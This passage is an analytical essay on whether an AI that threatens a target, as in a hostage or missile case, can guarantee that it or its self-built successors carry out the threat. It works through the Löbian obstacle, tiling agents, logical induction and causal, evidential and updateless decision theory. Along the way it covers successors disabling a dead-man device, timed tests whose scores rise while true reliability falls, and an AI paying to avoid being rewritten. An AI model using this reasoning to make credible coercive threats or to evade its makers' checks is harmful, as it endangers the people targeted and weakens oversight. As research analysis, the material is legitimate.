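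A limit on the number of handovers is a fairly mild handicap for a threat with an end date. If the threat expires after ten years and the AI replaces itself every day, it needs about 3,650 levels, and the logic allows it to start at that level. An executor that has to aim a weapon will also rarely need theorems about hydras. The limit is more serious for a threat that has to stand indefinitely, as the one in the hostage case might. The threatener also has to choose the starting level in advance, so the levels run out early if saboteurs force its successors to rebuild themselves more often than it planned.

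### Doing no wrong and doing the job

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were writing about AI that should stay safe while it improves itself. For that purpose, an offspring that does nothing is disappointing but harmless, so it makes sense that their criterion accepts one. They did not apply the model to threats. The extension to threats that follows requires the parent to prove a good deal more.

An offspring that never acts after the target refuses takes no unacceptable action, so it meets the criterion even though the threat has failed. With the figures used earlier, the threatener has paid 1 to build an executor, and the target has refused without losing anything. The criterion limits the false execution rate, f, because it rules out harming a target that conceded, but it allows execution reliability, q, to be zero.

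The parent therefore needs a second proof, which shows that if the target refuses, A0 will find a proof that some action imposes the penalty and will take that action in time.

Löb's theorem doesn't block all of this. By fact (a), whatever A1 can prove, it can also prove to be provable. If A1 has already proved that launching from a certain silo would punish the target, it knows that A0 could prove the same, and it can store the proof for A0 to use. But A1 can do this only for actions it has thought of. For any other action, A0 has to search for a proof. Searching through all possible strings of symbols will eventually find any proof that exists, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of length 100, and useful proofs are usually longer. A1 would have to prove that A0 has a much better search method that works fast enough on problems A1 has never seen.

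One design in the paper shows the gap between the two proofs especially clearly. It splits an agent into a part that suggests proofs and a part that verifies them, and only the verifier has to be trustworthy. At worst, a faulty or dishonest suggester withholds a good proof, and the agent then does nothing. This is attractive for a safe AI, but for a threatener it means that the untrusted part can stop the threat from being carried out just by failing to suggest a proof.

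Even the protection for a target that concedes depends on the reasoning being purely logical. Extra information never makes a valid logical proof invalid, but it can change a probability. The paper illustrates this with an agent that accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average. The agent accepts a bet on a coin toss that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, because the bet is worth $30 on average. If the agent then learns that the coin has landed tails, the bet is worth only $10. A suggester can therefore get the agent to accept a bad bet by hiding how the coin landed. In the same way, a suggester that hides a receipt for payment could make a refusal look likely enough to justify harm. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff deal with this by requiring the offspring to observe every uncertain quantity before it acts, which the executor in the hostage case has no way to do.

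The successor may also keep putting the job off. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this the procrastination paradox. Suppose A0 trusts its future selves without needing proof that they are reliable. On the day after the refusal, it could carry out the threat or leave the job to tomorrow's version. It trusts tomorrow's version, so waiting seems just as good. The next day it reasons the same way. Every day it concludes that the harm will come, but it never does. Such an agent tends to be consistent, but it isn't sound, because it believes something false. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is instead inconsistent.

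A deadline would break this loop. If the penalty has to fall within 30 days, the agent on day 30 has no later self to leave it to, so it can meet the goal only by acting. The agent on day 29 then has good reason to leave the penalty to the agent on day 30. But a successor that reasons this way may always wait until the last day, which gives the target a month to find and disable it.

### Why a fixed rule escapes

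The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise if A0 is instead a machine that follows one rule: if refused, impose the penalty. A1 can read the program and see that only the input "refused" makes it send a launch order. A1 can also prove, once and in advance, that the launch order leads to the penalty, given its assumptions about the missile. Since the machine never proves anything, A1 never has to infer from "A0 has a proof" that the conclusion is true.

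The same short check shows both that the machine won't launch on the wrong input and that it will launch on the right one. As with any simple device, the check doesn't show that the sensor's reading of "refused" is correct.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks why nobody thinks a calculator runs into the Löbian obstacle. Another replies that a calculator's memory changes while its rules stay the same, just as Tetris moves blocks without changing its rules. This can't be the whole answer, as a further reply points out, because a universal Turing machine (a mathematical model of a general-purpose computer) also has fixed rules, and it can run a program that rewrites itself.

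A better test is whether the parent can establish the outcome without relying on conclusions the machine has yet to reach. A calculator passes this test because its maker can prove that the adding circuit adds. A program that searches for proofs and acts on them fails, even if its code never changes, because the parent can prove that the program searches as designed and still be unable to prove that its conclusions are true.

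Fixed rules also avoid the limit on the number of successors. Suppose the machine has a second rule, to build an exact copy of itself before it wears out. A1 can prove that if one copy follows both rules, so does the next, and then conclude by ordinary mathematical induction that every later copy does too. No copy has to approve another's reasoning. This line of machines could in principle go on without end, but every machine in it would be exactly as clever as the first.

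### Why a more capable successor loses the exemption

A target may act to stop a fixed rule from being carried out. If the rule is to launch from a certain silo, the target can destroy the silo before refusing the demand. A more capable successor might find another way to do the harm, which is a large part of why a threatener would want one. But A1 can't have proved beforehand that this other way would work, because it hadn't thought of it.

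The general point is called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presents a paper on the subject by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that an agent has to reason about a smarter successor abstractly. If the agent could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. Its trust in the successor therefore can't depend on such predictions.

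Yudkowsky and Herreshoff build this into their model by letting A1 reason about A0's actions only in general. A1 may prove something about every action A0 could take, such as that A0's motors need a valid proof before they move, but it isn't allowed to work out which action A0 will choose. A fixed rule escapes the obstacle by breaking this restriction. If A1 keeps to the restriction, it can conclude at most that A0 will have proved its chosen action acceptable, and then it needs the step from 2 to 3 again.

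A threatener would struggle to turn a clever successor into a very long fixed rule by listing the right response to every situation in advance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers agents that choose their whole policy in one calculation, and concludes that nobody could build a powerful agent that way. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. The number of situations also grows too quickly. When Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give A0 sensors, their simplest method makes A1 check every combination of readings. Twenty yes-or-no sensors have about a million combinations, and a hundred have more than 10^30. A general proof can cover all of them at once if one simple rule gives the right answer everywhere, but then the threatener hardly needs a clever successor.

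A more promising idea is to let the successor punish the refusal however it likes, but add a simple device that launches the missile if the successor has not punished the refusal by day 30. A1 can verify the device directly, so a minimum punishment seems guaranteed whatever the successor thinks.

The guarantee holds only if the successor leaves the device alone. To prove that it will, A1 has to prove something about all the successor's future actions, which brings back the obstacle. Forbidding the successor to alter the device isn't enough either. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that an agent that may not make certain changes to itself could build something outside itself that makes them, and the successor could likewise build something that alters the device. The threatener would have to design a physical barrier that an agent more capable than itself can't get past.

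### How far the model applies to real AI

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not claim that the Löbian obstacle will stop anyone from building AI, including AI that modifies itself. In his post, Yudkowsky describes the paper as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but he defends the research with a comparison to chess. Knowing how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Still, he argues, someone who couldn't describe the unlimited player would be confused about chess itself and would have little hope of building a limited one. He allows that self-modifying AI might not be like chess in this respect.

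One commenter objected that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that work on any one of them will probably turn out to be irrelevant. The commenter asked why this model should be a better guide than treating the AI as something like the Chinese economy, which is also a powerful process that improves itself. The reply was that a precise model at least lets researchers say exactly what it fails to cover. That is a good reason to study the model, but it doesn't show that a real AI would be subject to the model's limits.

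The main doubt is about the rule that an agent acts only on proof. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, though they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. An AI willing to accept a 1% risk of error could build its successor without completing step 3, much as an employer hires someone without proving that they will do the job.

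The obstacle therefore affects what a threatener can truthfully claim much more than what its successor will do. Suppose an AI announces that it has proved its successor will carry out the threat. If the successor is an open-ended reasoner that uses a system as strong as the AI's own, anyone assessing the threat has good reason to doubt the announcement. The successor might still be completely reliable. An outsider who reasons in a stronger system might even be able to prove that the successor's actions will always be acceptable, though that proof alone would not show that it will ever act.

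Researchers still take the obstacle seriously, but they increasingly look for trust that falls short of proof. Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor and aims only for approximate trust over a limited period.

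## Testing the known ways around the proof problem

Every known way around the Löbian obstacle has a drawback. Some keep the proofs but introduce a false belief or a weaker notion of truth, while others replace proof with probabilities. A threatener needs a method that can still establish that its successor will never harm a target that concedes and will eventually harm a target that refuses.

A consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic proves only true "never" claims, even if it proves falsehoods of other kinds. If a "never" claim is false, the exception happens at some particular moment, and a long enough calculation can confirm it, given a model of the successor and its surroundings that is exact enough to calculate from. The system can prove whatever a finite calculation confirms, so if it also proved the false claim, it would contradict itself. A consistent system can still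 prove a false "eventually" claim, because a thousand days without harm don't rule out harm the next day.

### Theories that predict an end to the line

In the scheme where each agent trusts only a weaker successor, the levels eventually run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a sequence of theories that never runs out. It relies on a test that every whole number passes, although the theories can't prove this. For example, a number could pass if it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Nearly all mathematicians believe that no such proof exists.

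The theories are called T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. If n passes the test, Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic plus axioms stating that whatever the next theory proves is true. If n fails, Tₙ is ordinary arithmetic alone. An agent that reasons in T₅ can check that 5 passes, so it can trust a successor that reasons in T₆, which can trust one that reasons in T₇. Weaver observes that every agent in such a line keeps at least a minimum strength fixed at the start.

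Löb's reasoning still applies to an endless line of trust, and it forces each of these theories to prove that some number fails the test. As a result, every agent falsely believes that the line will end, although no agent can ever say when.

If set theory is consistent, these theories are too, and their "never" claims are true. A target that concedes is therefore still protected. But if the target refuses, the successor could connect its missile to a program that searches for a number that fails the test and launches if it finds one. The successor can prove that this program will launch the missile, so by its own standards it has carried out the threat. In fact, the search runs forever and the missile never launches.

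### Proving safety for an unspecified number of steps

Benja Fallenstein's repair, called parametric polymorphism, avoids the false belief. It adds a symbol K, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a limited form of trust. If K is above zero and the system proves that some property holds for K, then the property holds for K − 1.

Suppose that each agent may act only after proving that nothing unacceptable will happen for K steps. It can approve a successor that follows the same rule:

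1. The successor will act only on a proof that nothing unacceptable happens in the K steps after it starts.
2. By the new axioms, nothing unacceptable happens in the first K − 1 of those steps.
3. Building the successor takes one step, which the agent can check directly.
4. So nothing unacceptable happens in the K steps from now.

The successor can repeat the argument with the same system and the same K, so later AIs in the line don't get weaker. The system is also sound whatever number K stands for. If K is 0, the new axioms have no content, so they can't be false. The theorems are then true for K = 0, which makes the axioms true for K = 1, and so on for every whole number. Someone outside the system can therefore put a million in place of K and believe the result.

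This guards well against false execution, but it works less well for guaranteeing that the punishment happens. A threatener might want its successor to prove that the punishment will happen within K steps, but anything the system proves has to be true when K is 0. The successor could prove the claim only if the punishment happened immediately, which leaves no time to repair a damaged weapon.

A fixed deadline lets an agent account for the trust lost at each handover. With 30 days left, the agent can aim to prove that if K is at least 30, the punishment will be imposed by the deadline. Its successor the next day proves the same with 29 in place of 30, and this drop of one matches the step of trust lost in the handover. On the last day the condition is that K is at least 0, which is always true, so the final agent has to prove that its own action will impose the punishment. Each agent still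 needs a separate reason to think that its successor will find an action to take.

### Replacing truth with a right to assert

Weaver changes the condition under which an agent may act. A statement is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. Weaver's "capture" rule lets an agent infer from any statement that the statement is assertible. Weaver leaves out the reverse rule, "release", under which whatever is assertible is true, because accepting it would mean accepting all justifications as sound, including any that relied on release.

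With capture alone, a system can prove that whatever it proves is assertible. Weaver adds an axiom stating that the system's other axioms are assertible, and capture makes that axiom assertible too. If A and "A implies B" are both assertible, so is B, so every line of a proof is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't block this result because the system hasn't proved that whatever it proves is true.

The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" shows why release has to be dropped. If the sentence is true, it isn't assertible, but by capture it is, so the system can refute the sentence. With release, the system could then prove that the refuted sentence isn't assertible. That is what the sentence states, so the system would both prove and refute it.

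Weaver then adds a rule that if a statement licenses an action, so does the statement that it is assertible. The machine from the previous section, whose assistant reports a proof, can now act without checking the proof line by line. The rule also helps with a threat that has no end date. An AI may know that, for any given day, it can prove the threat is in force. Weaver shows that no consistent system of the usual kind can always turn that knowledge into a proof that the threat is in force every day. With the new predicate, the AI can at least conclude that "the threat is in force every day" is assertible, and act on that.

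Weaver finds the problem much harder when the second agent also acts, instead of only thinking as an assistant does. One suggestion is to forbid it to act, which would rule out an executor. The other lets an agent act once it has proved that its goal is assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that the goal is assertible, and so on through κ₁ layers. Approving a successor uses up one layer, so the successor works with κ₂, which is κ₁ − 1, and the next with κ₃. This list of symbols is consistent even though it never ends and no ordinary number can be reduced by one forever without reaching zero. Any contradiction would involve only finitely many of the symbols, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite part of the list. Weaver thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard solution.

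The larger difficulty for a threatener is that this argument assumes the parent can already prove that its successor will act in some way. Weaver suggests that this could be trivial if a brute-force method is known to work. Otherwise, one could redefine the goal so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing also counts as acceptable. A successor with that goal could search for a way to punish the target, find none, and treat its job as done.

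*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* drops a different assumption, fact (c) in the proof of Löb's theorem. Its agents can know something without knowing that they know it. Step 5 of the proof then fails, and the agents can consistently hold that whatever they know is true. But the logics describe knowledge and belief rather than how agents build successors, so a threatener would still have to work out how one such agent could approve another.

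### Allowing a small error

Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), replaced proof with probability. They showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any error above zero. If P(φ) is the probability it gives to φ, the rule is:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

If the probability lies strictly between two limits, the system is certain that it does. The proof shows that such a system exists but gives no way to compute it.

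The small error lets the system handle paradoxes. For example, it gives probability 1 to a sentence that states that its own probability is below 1. The system is therefore certain that this probability is below 1, but also that it is above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on. In effect, it believes that the probability falls short of 1 by less than any amount it can specify, much as the agents in the descending line believe that an end will come but can't say when. Fallenstein later showed that agents relying on this rule can still put a job off forever.

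Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning comes from the same small error. A proof modeled on Löb's would use a sentence L, defined as "if L's probability is at least 95%, then P". The proof requires that whenever L's probability is at least 95%, the system is certain that it is. But if the probability is exactly 95%, the system can be certain only that it exceeds 94.9%, 94.99% and so on. None of these bounds is enough to establish the condition in L, so the proof fails.

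An agent can therefore believe "if my successor is very confident of something, it is probably true" without having to believe everything. But the failure of Löb's theorem only makes such trust possible and doesn't give the agent a reason for it.

### Trusting beliefs that come from longer thought

The positive result in *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as it calculates further. The probabilities work like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The prices therefore come to reflect any pattern that such a strategy could exploit.

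The self-trust theorem compares beliefs on day n with beliefs on a later day m:

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Here φₙ is the statement considered on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Pₘ(φₙ) is the probability the algorithm will give it on day m, and pₙ is a chosen threshold. Ind is 0 if Pₘ(φₙ) is at or below pₙ, and increases smoothly to 1 as Pₘ(φₙ) rises slightly above pₙ. Eₙ is the expectation on day n, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows".

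Dividing both sides by the last expectation gives the rough meaning. On the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, the algorithm now gives that statement a probability of at least about 95%. This holds even if its current probability without that supposition is low.

This is stronger than expecting one's beliefs to stay the same on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that a reasoner could meet that weaker condition and still distrust its future beliefs. For example, it could assign a statement 50% probability today while expecting to become confident in it exactly when it is false.

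The smooth switch matters for the same reason as the small error in the 2013 system. Consider the statement "on day m, the algorithm will give this statement a probability below 50%". If the algorithm learns that the later probability will be 50% or more, it correctly concludes that the statement is false. With a sharp switch, the theorem would wrongly require it to defer to the later probability.

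*Logical Induction* also shows that an algorithm starting from ordinary arithmetic can learn to trust the consistency of a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, for proofs up to any length it can compute. The descending levels could not offer this. If a theory is consistent, the "never" claims it proves are true, so a threatener could gain some confidence that a more powerful reasoner would not wrongly harm a target that conceded.

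An AI has weaker support for its confidence that a successor will carry out the threat after a refusal. The self-trust theorem concerns the beliefs about mathematics that the same algorithm will hold after more thought. It doesn't cover a successor with a different design, or one that knows it should punish but decides not to. The guarantees also apply only in the long run. According to *Logical Induction*, one can ruin the algorithm's beliefs on day 23 by setting every probability to zero, and it will still satisfy the definition of a logical inductor. A successor that has to act only once, on a particular day, could have equally unreliable beliefs that day.

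### Why complete trust leads to delay

In the procrastination paradox from the previous section, an executor that trusts its later selves leaves the punishment to them forever. Yudkowsky's 2013 version shows how the same thing happens to agents that rely on proofs. An agent has to press a button, but it can be pressed on any day. A new agent takes over each day and presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

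Suppose each agent may treat whatever its successor proves as true. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. Because today's agent can trust that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case and leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

The agents in the descending line have exactly this much trust in their successors. Their theories are consistent, yet each agent proves the false statement that someone will press the button.

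A threatener might well give its executor the same rule, to avoid using resources to carry out the threat twice. Without a deadline, every executor in the line could then prove that the harm was coming and leave it to the next, so the harm would never happen.

A deadline prevents the last agent from leaving the job to a successor, and it also makes the agents' proofs more trustworthy. If "The harm will happen by day 30" is false, a finite calculation can refute it by checking all 30 days and finding no harm. So, as with a "never" claim, if a consistent system proves it, it is true. The deadline must be a definite date. "Before the last successor shuts down" would not work for the descending line, whose agents all believe that a last successor will come.

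An executor that distrusts its successors a little may also be more reliable than one that trusts them completely, at least when delay brings little benefit. Suppose punishing the target is worth 1 to the executor, whichever day it happens. If the executor trusts its successor completely, waiting is also worth 1, so any saving from delay makes it wait. If it thinks its successor has a 1% chance of failing, waiting is worth only 0.99, so it acts today unless delay would save more than 0.01. Making the punishment worth 1% less each day has the same effect.

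### Whether the obstacle matters without proofs

Most AI systems do not wait for a proof before they act, so researchers disagree about how much any of this matters in practice.

The best argument for taking the obstacle seriously is still that small risks add up over many changes. If an AI rewrites itself a million times, its goal has a 90% chance of surviving only if the risk of losing it in each rewrite is at most about one in ten million. Tests and ordinary judgement rarely justify that much confidence.

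Familiar methods of program verification don't obviously extend to this case, because they trace the variables and loops of an existing program. The first AI can't do that for its millionth version, which much more capable versions will have designed using principles the first AI doesn't know. It can argue about that version only in general terms, as the Vingean principle requires, so it faces the same obstacle again.

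Critics answer that useful proofs are often possible even when a general theorem limits what can be proved. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but engineers write programs that are easy to check and prove that many of them stop. An AI could likewise design its successor to be easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into a limited number of groups, list every possible move between groups, and check them all. Critics also note that people predict each other fairly well without formal proofs, and that nobody has produced a realistic AI design that the obstacle blocks.

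The comparison with engineers is a fair reply to anyone who wants to verify every possible successor, but it is a weaker reply to the Löbian obstacle, which arises even when an agent wants to approve an exact copy of itself. The critics' method works because it examines what the successor will do, which gets harder as the successor becomes more capable than its maker.

Limited computing power doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length. Here the theorem helps two identical programs cooperate, when each is written to cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. If they can prove that they cooperate, they will, so the theorem guarantees that both find the proof when the length limit is large enough. By the same reasoning,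 two simple executors would both punish a refusal if each is written to do so on finding a proof that the other will. This works because the maker can read both programs in full, which it can't usefully do with a more capable successor.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test for deciding whether an AI may adopt a change to itself can always reach a verdict, approve every real improvement and reject everything else. Their proof builds a program that runs the test on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. The equivalent for threats would be a successor that punishes a refusal only if its maker's test rejects that successor. The test would be wrong either way, because it would accept a successor that won't carry out the threat or reject one that would. The same limit applies to tests that use random choices, if their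 chance of error must be at most one in three for every candidate.

Moser and colleagues show that a test that accepts a candidate only with a valid proof misses infinitely many real improvements. A threatener can still use such a test, because it needs only one good successor. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that this approach is becoming practical, because language models can now propose changes together with proofs, and a small trusted program can check them. In Amin's example, a programming system accepts a change that makes "2 3 4" mean 2 × 3 × 4, which comes with a proof that everything that worked before still works, but refuses a change that would double every numerical result.

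A threatener could demand a similar proof that each change preserves its rule for punishing refusals. This would suit a rule it can state exactly, such as sending a launch order on a given input. But Amin also allows changes to the checker if another checker one level up approves them. If a successor could change every level, the threatener would again have to trust the successor's reasoning about its own standards. The threatener could avoid this by fixing the top level permanently, but then it could never correct that level.

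Trained networks seldom come with such proofs, so developers test them within limits on time and computing. Moser and colleagues show that a system can get worse even when the test works exactly as specified within those limits. They construct a series of updates that each raise the score on a timed test but lower the true score. For example, a threatener might test an executor on ten kinds of refusal and pass it on each case only if it punishes before the time limit.

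| Updates accepted | Punishes in time | Punishes after the limit | Never punishes | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the executor faster in one case and useless in another. If all ten kinds of refusal are equally likely, its execution reliability, q, falls from 100% to 50% while every test shows an improvement. This can happen without anyone tampering with the executor or trying to fool the test. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but it remains an open question how fast the true score can fall when proposed updates adapt to the testing schedule.

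## Checking whether the agent needs to be bound at all

The checks so far assume that an agent would not carry out a threat after the target refused unless something bound it to. That depends on the agent's decision theory, the rule it uses to choose an action given its beliefs and goals. Under some decision theories, the agent would carry out the threat without being bound, so it would have no reason to rewrite itself or build a special executor.

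### Three agents facing the same refusal

Suppose the target has just refused. Executing the threat would cost the threatener 2, and walking away would cost nothing.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers only what its act would bring about, so it walks away.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, given what it already knows. EDT and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box, which holds $1,000. Taking only the closed box is evidence that the money is there, so an evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent takes both,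 because its choice can't change what the predictor has already done. After a target refuses a threat, though, neither agent would carry it out. The evidential agent already knows that the target refused, so it expects only a further loss of 2 from carrying out the threat.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation. A threatener that follows UDT therefore chooses between its two policies as if the target had not yet answered. If the target can predict the policy and concedes only to a threatener that would execute, "execute if refused" yields 10 and "walk away if refused" yields 0. The agent adopts the first policy and follows it even if the target refuses.

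According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent that acts as it would have precommitted to act must depart from ordinary decision-making in two ways. It must choose a rule instead of a single act, and it must not take its observations as given while choosing. The first change alone would not help a threatener. If the threatener compared rules while taking the refusal as given, "walk away" would still score 2 higher.

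UDT doesn't lead an agent to execute every threat. Let a be the probability, judged beforehand, that the target concedes if the policy is to execute, and suppose the target never concedes otherwise. The policy of executing is then worth 10a − 2(1 − a) = 12a − 2, which is positive only if a is greater than 1/6.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a promise that raises the same issue. A driver finds someone dying in a desert and offers a lift into town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential agents know they wouldn't pay once in town, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them in the desert. An agent that follows functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, would pay, so it gets the lift. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*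 (2020) describes this as commitment without cost, since an agent facing an accurate predictor treats its own decision process as if it were a public commitment. A threatener like this would avoid the loss of 1 from building an executor, provided the target could predict it.

### Why causal and evidential agents would change themselves

A causal agent can see the same advantage before it makes the demand. It would give something up to be rewritten so that it carries out the threat after a refusal, provided the target will inspect the rewritten version before answering.

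Soares and Fallenstein show how much the timing matters. In their example, a causal agent will be copied and will then play a one-off game against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If its first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it declines, even though its preferences are the same. The copy is still certain to make the same choice, but the agent's rewrite can no longer cause that choice.

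An evidential agent has its own reasons to change, as another of their examples shows. There is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a message asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't, and otherwise sends nothing. Once the message arrives, the evidential agent pays, because paying is good news: it means there is no scandal. But before any message comes, an agent that would pay can expect to lose $100.2 million, nearly all of it to the researcher, while an agent that would refuse can expect to lose only $0.6 million. The evidential agent would therefore like to turn itself into one that refuses before the message can arrive.

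Philosophers disagree about whether a decision theory is worse if its followers would want to abandon it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, but they report that some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that rationality can require different things at different times. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* distinguishes binding oneself from deciding. On his view, an agent that has bound itself to take one box later carries out that plan like an automaton, without deciding to take the box.

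The distinction matters when assessing a threat. A causal agent that has bound itself contains an instruction that its ordinary reasoning would reject, so every question about devices and fixed rules applies to it. An updateless agent is willing to carry out a threat because of the same reasoning it uses for everything else, so it has no separate instruction to regard as a defect.

### Commitments that only look forward

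A causal agent that can rewrite itself won't necessarily end up updateless, because it values a rewrite only for what the rewrite will cause. The discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* includes an argument that it would, since an ordinary utility maximiser should accept if someone offers it a rewrite today that will make it keep a costly commitment tomorrow. That argument works only for commitments whose benefits are still to come.

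Soares and Fallenstein conclude that at any time t, an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would rewrite itself to follow from then on whatever commitments would have been best to make at t, judged by what making them at t could cause. Arbital calls the rewritten agent "Son of CDT" in an article of the same name. This agent takes account of others' predictions about it only if its creation causally affected them. Any further agents it builds inherit the same cut-off at t, so they too disregard predictions that the original rewrite didn't affect.

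Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap with a case of blackmail. A researcher steals an AI's original source code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. After the theft, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. If the researcher can work out from the stolen code that the AI would do this, the researcher won't release the virus. But a causal AI reasons that rewriting itself can't affect what the researcher learns from the stolen code. If it believes the researcher will conclude from the code that it would pay, it expects the virus whether or not it rewrites itself. It would then rather lose $100 million than $150 million, and might pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

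The same reasoning also limits an AI that makes threats. Suppose a target copied the threatener's code in January and will base its answer on that copy alone. If a causal threatener rewrites itself in February, it gains nothing from including this target in its new commitments, because the rewrite can't change the January copy. If the target refuses, the threatener therefore won't carry out the threat. Distance has the same effect as an early date, so in the hostage case a causal AI would never bind itself to harm its captives, and neither would the successors of its rewritten self. The one exception would be a target in a branch of the quantum multiverse that split off after the rewrite, because the rewrite would be in that branch's past too.

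Whether an evidential agent has reason to adopt a threatening policy depends on what it already knows. As long as it hasn't worked out how the distant civilisation responds to threats, it can treat its own decision to adopt the policy as evidence that the civilisation predicted this and gave in. Once it has worked out that the civilisation refuses, adopting the policy no longer provides that evidence. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) relies on similar correlations to support cooperation, arguing that taking distant agents' values into account makes it more likely that they do the same.

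The table shows what each agent would do after a refusal, assuming that the threat looked worthwhile beforehand and that the causal and evidential agents had a chance to rewrite themselves.

| How the target settled its answer | Causal agent, rewritten | Evidential agent, rewritten | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It inspected the threatener after the rewrite | Executes | Executes | Executes |
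| It used a copy of the code from before the rewrite | Walks away | Executes, if it made the rewrite before learning the answer | Executes |
| It reasoned about the threatener from out of reach | Walks away | Executes, if it made the rewrite before working out the answer | Executes |

A causal agent might still carry out its threat if it isn't sure whether it is in a simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from the idea that someone facing Newcomb's problem may be inside a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. Taking only that box would then cause the predictor to fill it. Similarly, if a target predicts the threatener by simulating its reaction to a refusal, a threatener that sees a refusal may be the simulated one. If so, executing the threat would cause the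 real target to concede. A threatener that cares about the real threatener's gains and gives probability p to being simulated expects to gain 10p and lose 2(1 − p) by executing, so it executes when p is above one in six. This would not work against a target that predicts by general reasoning, without running a simulation detailed enough for the threatener to think it might be inside it.

### When an agent trusts its later self

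An updateless agent appears to need no binding, but this needs proof. Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, yet Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that it tiles. *Understanding Trust* sketches some proofs.

One way to check is to treat an agent as a series of moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. This trust depends on which modifications are available, so an agent might trust its later self when the only alternative is a crude rewrite but stop trusting it when someone offers a better one. A threatener that trusts its later self in this sense doesn't expect to gain by binding it.

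UDT comes in two versions. In UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately:

π*(o) = the action a that maximises E[u | π*(o) = a]

Here o is what the agent observes, π* is its policy, and u is how well things go by its own lights. E is the expectation according to the agent's starting beliefs, before it takes o into account. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses all its responses together:

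π* = the policy π that maximises E[u | π* = π]

Dai proposed the second version because UDT 1.0 agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If a UDT 1.0 agent thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red in the other round, it does better by pressing red in this one. It can reason this way in both rounds and end up with $5 instead of $10. A threatener could fail in the same way if carrying out the threat took two steps, such as arming a weapon in one situation and firing it in another. If it expected not to fire the weapon, it would see no reason to arm it.

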